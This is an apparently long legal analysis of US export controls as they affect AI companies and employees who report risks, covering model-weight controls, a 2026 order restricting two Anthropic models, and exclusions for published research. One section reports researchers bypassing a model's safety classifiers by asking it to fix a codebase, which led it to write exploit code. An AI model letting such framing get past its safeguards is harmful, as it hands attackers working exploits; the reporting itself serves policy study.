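Universities, national laboratories and defence companies employ many foreign researchers, and they manage the deemed-export risk with technology control plans. A plan sets out who may see controlled material and how the organisation keeps it from everyone else. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt such plans to cover their staff's use of internal models. Under its proposal, companies would log what employees ask internal models, screen personnel and restrict digital and physical access. They would also train staff in export law and audit the system regularly.

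The EAR are more exact about offices outside the United States that rely on one of the exemptions for foreign staff. The office screens each employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, and the employee signs a non-disclosure agreement promising not to pass on controlled technology in breach of the EAR. The office must keep the screening records for five years or as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in those countries poses a risk of diversion.

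A good plan would help a careful whistleblower by labelling which pages are controlled and listing which colleagues may read them. It could also make internal warnings harder. Posting a controlled transcript in a company-wide safety channel would release it to every foreign employee who opened it, so the whistleblower might have to describe the failure there in general terms and send the evidence only to colleagues on the list. If the best expert on that failure is a foreign researcher without access, the company may need a licence before that researcher can check the evidence.

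## The January 2025 controls on model weights

Item (d), the model's weights, first got its own entry on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced AI chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology rather than software.

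BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. BIS also worried that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and that further copying would be difficult to stop after even one leak. On that reasoning, sending the weights even to a trustworthy expert abroad is dangerous, because it creates another copy that someone could steal.

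### The training threshold

4E091 covered the "parameters" of any model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, unless an exclusion applied. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of ability, because models with the same architecture tend to perform better when trained with more computation. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting or selecting the data.

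A technical note in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026) works through the count for a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of training data forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. For D pieces of data the total is:

operations = 6 × N × D

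Engineers use the same formula as an approximation for large language models, with D as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the threshold.

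The count could also include another model's training. Developers often train a model partly on text that an existing model has written. If more than ten per cent of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it too. Suppose both conditions applied to the 400-billion-weight model, and the model that generated its data took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The 400-billion-weight model's total would be at least 1.16 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 could cover it even though neither model's training reached the threshold alone. An employee who knew only the size of the model and of its training data could easily misjudge whether 4E091 covered it.

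### Open models, weaker models and fine-tuning

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. BIS thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, partly because independent researchers could use such models to study safety. It also knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since anyone planning to misuse a model could download the better one. The cutoff was the number of training operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If that number was 1.5 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be exempt. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. A company could classify its own model using any official guidance or technical opinions the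 government had published, or ask BIS to classify it.

If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new weights stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ figure comes from the entry itself, but BIS's explanation of the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵.

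Suppose that the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that matching it would take the same number. A quarter of that is 2.25 × 10²⁵, so the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵. If a company trains the open model further with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the company's private weights are still exempt. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵ instead, the entry covers them.

### Who could receive the weights

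Suppose item (d) is the weights of the 1-trillion-weight model and no exclusion applies. Sending them to any other country, including Canada, would have required a licence or a licence exception. BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications for 18 destinations and denial for the rest. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland and Switzerland were not among them, so an employee who wanted to send the weights to a regulator in Warsaw would probably have been refused a licence.

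Licence Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) waived the licence requirement if the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 countries. The recipient could also keep the weights at its offices in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The exception also required the exporter to ensure that the recipient had adopted specific security measures against diversion, meaning theft or transfer to someone who should not have the weights. BIS set out these measures in three paragraphs of its data centre guidelines and gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with them, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. The UK AI Security Institute might have been able to meet such conditions, but a professor in Paris working on a laptop probably could not have.

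According to BIS, AIA was the only licence exception available for 4E091, so GOV, the exception for cooperating governments, would not have helped an employee send weights to a foreign safety institute. AIA might have been an improvement on GOV for sending weights to the European Commission's AI Office. GOV may exclude the Office, whereas AIA depended on where the recipient was headquartered, and the Commission is headquartered in Belgium.

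The rule was much more lenient towards foreign staff. Its worldwide licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies or other bodies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 destinations. Under that requirement, a Chinese engineer in an American AI company's San Francisco office could work with the weights, and a colleague could give the engineer a copy there, without a licence. The exemption depended on the recipient's employer, not the reason for sharing, so its wording could even have covered a French reporter working in New York for an American newspaper. It did not cover sending the file abroad. 4E091 also had separate anti-terrorism controls for Iran, Syria and North Korea, which could still have applied if the engineer was Iranian.

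The rule could apply to employees of foreign AI companies because BIS extended it to weights produced abroad in facilities that used certain advanced chips or servers subject to US export rules. A British employee who sent a London company's weights to a colleague in Warsaw could have broken US law, even if neither of them had ever been to the United States.

### What the entry left out

4E091 covered only values that a model learns in training. A memo about a failed safety test, the test scores and the test method contain no such values, so the entry did not affect items (a) and (b). It also did not affect the transcripts in item (c), but those could still be controlled technology because of what the model had written in them.

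The entry also did not cover training methods. Listing a product often brings controls on the information needed to make it, and the neighbouring entry, 4E001, restricts technology for developing certain listed equipment and software. But BIS had listed weights as technology rather than as equipment or software, so 4E001 did not cover the methods for producing them. An employee could describe how the company trained the model without triggering either entry, as long as the description did not reveal something else on the list, such as how to develop a controlled chip.

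A report on the inside of a model could be a harder case, because interpretability researchers sometimes print the values of a few weights to show what part of a network does. The entry set no minimum number of parameters, so on a literal reading a page of them could have needed a licence. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to restrict an extract that nobody could run, but an employee would have had to rely on that assumption or remove the numbers. A report could have included the signals that pass through a network while it answers a question, because those are not learned in training.

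The rule also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. This fits BIS's earlier approach to hosted software. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes several advisory opinions in which BIS found no export when foreign users ran software on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An employee trying to convince a foreign expert could have let the expert question the model remotely instead of sending the weights. That would have avoided 4E091, although the answers could still have contained controlled technology and the company might have regarded the access as a breach of its rules.

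### How the rule ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and BIS published it two days later. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but just before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department issued two versions of the announcement. The PDF, dated May 12, said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while the May 13 web page said it had "announced" one. Both told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

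Many people took this to mean that the rule was gone. On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was finished. In February, Commerce sent an implementing rule to the White House for review, but withdrew it in March.

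GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, treated the rescission and the refusal to enforce separately. Commerce had only planned the rescission, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The refusal to enforce was a finished policy that applied to everyone, and GAO concluded that it was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send a rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and gives Congress a chance to disapprove it. Commerce argued that it was merely deciding how to use its enforcement staff. GAO disagreed, partly because Commerce had also said the policy would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

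The electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) supports GAO's account, since its text of August 12, 2026 still contained 4E091 in full, with its threshold, notes and worldwide licence requirement. The BIS rule formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091 but kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made chips. Sources that called the AI Diffusion Rule "rescinded" in 2025 were therefore early, and those that still call it "unenforced" are out of date.

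### Disclosures before and after November 2026

An employee who sends the weights abroad today does not need a licence under 4E091. Weights would ordinarily be EAR99, if they are technology at all, but sending them to some destinations or recipients still requires a licence. BIS can also restrict a model without adding it to the control list. Mayer Brown describes how BIS restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, with an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company.

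Anyone who sent covered weights abroad between May 15, 2025 and November 18, 2026 faces more legal risk. The licence requirement was in force throughout, and repealing a rule does not ordinarily excuse earlier violations. The law firm Pillsbury, writing after the GAO decision, pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act has a five-year limitation period. The government could therefore, in principle, bring a case in 2031 over weights sent to Warsaw in June 2026. General Prohibition Ten puts other people at risk too, because it also covers dealing with an item while knowing that it was exported unlawfully.

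A prosecution for breaching 4E091 alone still seems unlikely. The government publicly announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Pillsbury thinks companies could argue that they relied on this. An employee could make the same argument, since the announcement was not limited to companies. But GAO considers the suspension invalid because Commerce never submitted the policy to Congress, so a court might treat the announcement as a reason for leniency but not as permission.

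## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No entry on the control list covered the models themselves, and the government was not enforcing 4E091, the entry for weights. Commerce instead sent the company an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and without public rulemaking.

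### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce does not publish the letters, although public restrictions often follow. They usually concern specific customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign person.

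A letter also needs less agreement inside the government than a licence does. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. He testified that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter relied partly on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. This section lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which, read literally, would apply even to a licence for a Canadian engineer.

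End-use restrictions normally override licence exceptions, but § 744.22 keeps the part of Licence Exception GOV that covers US agencies. If a letter relied only on § 744.22, an employee could probably still send restricted technology to a US embassy for official use. The Anthropic letter also cited a second power, and the part the press quoted mentions no exceptions.

### From release to shutdown

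Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Accounts differ on whether the government objected to the release. A source close to the company said officials were told of it several times in advance and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the models and Anthropic had declined, an account that Lawfare repeats.

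On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

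Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), requires a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, to "any destination worldwide" or any foreign person. Lutnick wrote that the models were at risk of being diverted to foreign military intelligence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

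The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff but did not forbid Americans from using the models. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, Americans included, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### Partial return and withdrawal

Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). The members asked for the evidence behind the order and asked whether other companies' unrestricted models had the same capability.

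Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, ended the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than one hundred US companies and government agencies, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2026)*.

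Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but with more safeguards, stayed restricted. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

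Anthropic's own list of promises is longer. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government testing. An executive order issued ten days before the letter had set up a voluntary framework for such cooperation. Kessler testified that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the framework, which may make it less voluntary in practice.

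### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

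Anthropic described the same technique as asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, said that a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The later account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, could produce the same exploit.

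Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

If eight other models could write the same exploit, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get. It is harder to tell whether the same method, taken further, would have exposed abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic says the method exposed none, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government published no evidence for its view. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims.

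Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

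Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the letter addresses military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Section 744.22, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and it is hard to describe every export to every foreign person as specific. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could answer that any foreign customer might pass access on to a Russian or Chinese agency, and that Anthropic could not verify who its users were. Mayer Brown accepts that the models'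 reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify requiring a licence for all foreign persons.

The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act and concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The text, reproduced by FindLaw, allows "interim controls" by informing a person that a licence is required, but the technology must be identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The natural reading is that a letter can temporarily replace a regulation only after the technology has been identified this way. Kessler's testimony suggests that no such process took place for these two models, although Commerce might argue that it had already identified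 a broader category that includes them.

Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using this power over anything described in 50 USC 1702(b), which includes the "informational materials" protected by the Berman Amendment. The amendment's limit therefore applies to one of the two powers in the letter. The Harvard essay treats it as a limit that applies to sanctions but not to the EAR, which may be true of the EAR in general. No court in this dispute decided whether a hosted model counts as informational material.

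### Is using a model an export?

Even with a valid power to require export licences, Commerce had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was "facially plausible", given the EAR's existing rules on technology, deemed exports and is-informed letters.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then separated three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. The model's answers could also qualify if they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. He was much more doubtful that access itself would qualify, and thought a ban on all foreign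 access would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

The Harvard essay goes further, arguing that ordinary access is not a "release" of technology because a customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS's advisory opinions on hosted software, three of which Mayer Brown dates to 2009, 2011 and 2014, support this view. The essay also rejects the theory based on the models' answers, because the letter named the two models but no controlled output.

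Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay therefore disagree less than "plausible" and "not a release" suggest. Both doubt that access alone is an export. They differ mainly on whether the risk of answers containing controlled information could still support the order. The letter's wording, which was not public when Rozenshtein wrote, favours the essay's view.

Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a user sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, giving the new model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Commerce could argue that if access lets a competitor copy the model's abilities, giving access amounts to releasing the model.

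The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the runnable form of a program. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access should likewise not count as a release just because laborious copying is possible.

The analogy works well for a foreign user in California but less well for one in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. But the user in Toronto receives only the model's answers, not the model in any form. A distilled model also has its own weights, so the copier has learned what the original can do without obtaining the original's weights. The essay has the better argument about ordinary customers, although large-scale distillation is a harder case than a single question.

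That argument is much weaker for staff who study a model's internals. The essay concedes that access to the weights is probably a release, so an employee who works with them directly would have a weaker case against the order than a customer with a chat account.

### The Legion lawsuit

The only lawsuit over the order reported in the press came from a customer, and Anthropic was not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

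Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act or any other statute allowed, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. According to Rasser, Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government can withdraw an is-informed letter within weeks, so a future order could also end before a judge rules on it.

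### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since otherwise Congress would not need to grant it. This gives the Harvard essay's position some support, but not much, because legislators also propose bills to confirm powers they think an agency already has. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerned advanced chips, so it did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

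If the bill became law, it would give BIS the power to control access, but BIS would still have to restrict a particular model through the control list or a letter. Even letting a foreign expert question a restricted model remotely could then need a licence, which could close off a safer way of reporting a danger.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved, appears not to affect ordinary access. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes it as authorising sanctions against the theft of AI models. If its definition of theft covers distillation, the government could punish the people who copy a model and would have less reason to cut off everyone else.

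### Consequences for people who report risks

The order showed that a model can become subject to a licence requirement within hours. Anthropic announced the letter the same day, but BIS does not publish such letters, and § 744.22 does not require a company to tell its staff about one. An employee could therefore check the control list in the morning, find no entry, and send a restricted file abroad that evening.

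It is unclear whether that employee would have broken the law. Section 744.22 applies to "you", the person whom BIS has informed, so an employee acting alone could argue that the requirement bound only the company. BIS could reply that the EAR forbid anyone to cause a violation. Both arguments are inferences from the text, and relying on the first would be a real risk for an employee. The letter restricted the models themselves, so it would not have covered a memo about a failed test or the test's scores.

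Foreign safety staff can also lose the model they study. The order expressly covered them, and Axios reported that many foreign-born workers at Anthropic needed the models for their jobs. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. None of these accounts describes a particular test that stopped, so it is only an inference that the order delayed a repair or hid a danger. But a researcher who cannot run a model cannot reproduce a failure, and would find it harder to convince others that the failure is real.

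The order may discourage people from reporting flaws they find. Sacks and Anthropic agree that the order followed from Amazon's jailbreak report, although Kessler testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A researcher who discovers a similar flaw now knows that telling officials could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people and lock foreign colleagues out of their work. There is no public evidence that anyone has kept quiet for this reason.

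The order may have the opposite effect in some cases. If Sacks is right that Anthropic could have avoided it by fixing the flaw, companies have a strong reason to take internal warnings seriously. A company may also be more eager to report a rival's flaws than its own, and Rasser objects that a competitor's private report led to the June shutdown.

Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would make it easier to report a minor flaw without triggering a shutdown, if the government agreed to use it. Lutnick's withdrawal letter reportedly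 left the decision to reimpose controls with Commerce and set no severity threshold for doing so.

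## Exclusions for published information and open research

An is-informed letter like Anthropic's or an entry on the control list can restrict only items that are subject to the EAR. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR. If a finding qualifies for either exclusion, an employee can give it to a foreign colleague or regulator without an export licence. The ITAR have a narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain".

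These exclusions matter mainly for the transcripts in item (c) and the weights in item (d). A memo saying that managers ignored a failed test is not technology, so it does not need an exclusion.

### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *Published*) excludes from control unclassified technology and software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy and posts on public websites. Some encryption software stays controlled even after publication, as do computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

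Under 2016 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading researchers counts as open if technically qualified people can apply and attendees may take notes. An AI safety workshop that bans notes would fail this test. A private chat group for trusted researchers would presumably fail too, because the public cannot join.

Under BIS guidance, a person may publish information that is still controlled, because publication itself removes the control. The guidance gives the example of a scientist who wants to publish a paper in a foreign journal, on technology that needs a licence for every country except Canada. The scientist needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question".

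When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definition of "published", commenters noticed how broad the exclusion was. One pointed out that, under the proposed wording, releasing controlled technology would free it from control. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since a site could be obscure and the post could be brief, and a third warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

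### Does a leak count?

The definition does not specify who must publish the information. It refers to restrictions on "further dissemination", which most naturally means limits on what readers may do with the information, not whether the person who posted it had permission. A commenter in the same rulemaking pointed out that the definition did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. That suggests a leaker may be liable for theft of trade secrets or breach of contract, but not for an unlicensed export.

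Older guidance was less favourable to publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) stated that scientists could publish without a licence wherever they worked, unless an employer had restricted publication. The 2016 version drops that qualification. It also discusses a researcher at a government-owned laboratory whose work does not qualify as fundamental research. The researcher needs a licence or an exception to share the results with foreign nationals, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public".

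Some compliance offices still read the rule more strictly. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, only a person who is free to release EAR information can make it publicly available, so someone bound by a non-disclosure agreement cannot. This is sensible advice for the university's own staff, but section 734.7 does not contain that wording.

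An unauthorised post probably counts as publication under the EAR, but an employee would be taking a risk by relying on this, because BIS's examples all involve people publishing their own work, and guidance does not bind a court. Publication also lifts the controls only on the information. The separate rules against supporting weapons programmes still apply, so someone who posts a complete protocol for a dangerous pathogen could be accused of breaking them, even if the protocol is no longer controlled technology.

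The exclusion favours the disclosure that does the most damage. If a transcript contains a controlled method for making a toxin, sending it privately to one careful expert in Mexico may require a licence, while posting it publicly probably does not. The same applies to weights, if BIS restricts them again. The exclusion therefore doesn't help an employee who wants to avoid both a violation and a disaster.

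If the employee asks a foreign friend to check the transcript on Monday and posts it on Friday, the later post does not excuse the earlier unlicensed release.

A company cannot rely on the exclusion just because its product is widely used. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order suggests that Anthropic had a plausible argument under section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software. But Anthropic had disseminated access to its models, not the weights or the code. The argument would be much stronger for a company that lets anyone download its model.

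### Research inside an AI company

The exclusion for fundamental research lets scientists discuss results before publishing them. It covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are "intended to be published". In section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

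BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, but it accepts that companies do fundamental research too. The test is whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so.

Most companies review papers before publication, and the purpose of the review determines whether the research qualifies for the open-research exclusion. A check that only protects patents does not disqualify the research, as long as it causes no more than a temporary delay. A sponsor can also check that the paper won't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. But if the company can use the review to keep the results themselves secret, the research does not qualify.

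The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a scientist who works on high-powered lasers in a company's basic research laboratory and wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. If the company's review allows it to withhold the results, the scientist may need a licence for the conversation. Once the company has cleared the results and the scientist intends to publish them, the scientist does not need a licence, even before the paper comes out.

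At an AI company that holds back papers for competitive reasons, safety researchers can discuss a cleared paper with anyone, but they can't rely on this exclusion for a result still under review, and still less for one that managers have decided to suppress. So the findings a whistleblower most wants to share are the least likely to qualify. The exclusion matters only if the finding contains technology that needs a licence. A suppressed paper on why a model gives deceptive answers would ordinarily be EAR99 at most.

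Under BIS guidance, if researchers leave some methods or results out of a paper for security reasons, the omitted part becomes subject to the EAR while the rest does not. For example, a safety team that publishes a study of how well models help with virology, but removes the most dangerous answers, may then need a licence to show those answers to a foreign expert. The decision to withhold them is not retroactive, so earlier conversations about the answers do not become violations.

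Sections 734.7 and 734.8 are alternatives, so a result that fails this test because the company has restricted it can still become published information if somebody posts it.

BIS warns that researchers on a government contract may face criminal sanctions under the EAR if they agree to a security review by the Defense Department and then share their results in breach of that agreement. But BIS also says in the same guidance that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information" and that other laws govern breach of contract. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the first concerns private sharing and the second concerns publication, but BIS does not say this.

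### The ITAR's public domain

The ITAR rule is a closed list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain*, information must be published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight channels:

- sales at newsstands and bookstores
- subscriptions open to anyone
- second-class mail
- libraries open to the public
- patents
- open conferences in the United States
- public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency"
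- fundamental research at accredited American institutions of higher learning.

The ITAR's list of publication channels does not mention websites. A post on the open internet seems to fit only the channel for public release in any form, which requires prior approval. An employee who posts a transcript containing missile design data therefore can't assume that posting it removes the data from ITAR control. The list also omits conferences abroad, so a talk in Montreal could count as publication under the EAR but not under the ITAR. The research channel excludes company laboratories, independent testing organisations and foreign universities, however openly they work.

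The text is less clear about newspapers. Data in a newspaper sold at newsstands seems to be in the public domain, and that part of the list does not mention approval. The State Department disagrees. Its proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), said that anyone who wants to publish technical data in a book, in a journal or on the internet must get authorisation first. The department described this as an existing requirement that it was only making more explicit. Under the proposal, data released without authorisation would remain controlled, and anyone who repeated it knowing that it had been released that way would break the law.

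Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) called this a Catch-22, because information in the public domain needs no licence unless someone put it there without the government's approval. State never added the proposed wording to the definition, which still contained the old list in February 2026. Stagg's *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (2025) lists ten rules the department intended to issue, none of them about revising the public domain definition. State's view is on record, but the regulation does not clearly support it for every kind of publication. An unauthorised leak of technical data carries a legal risk under the ITAR that it probably does not carry under the EAR.

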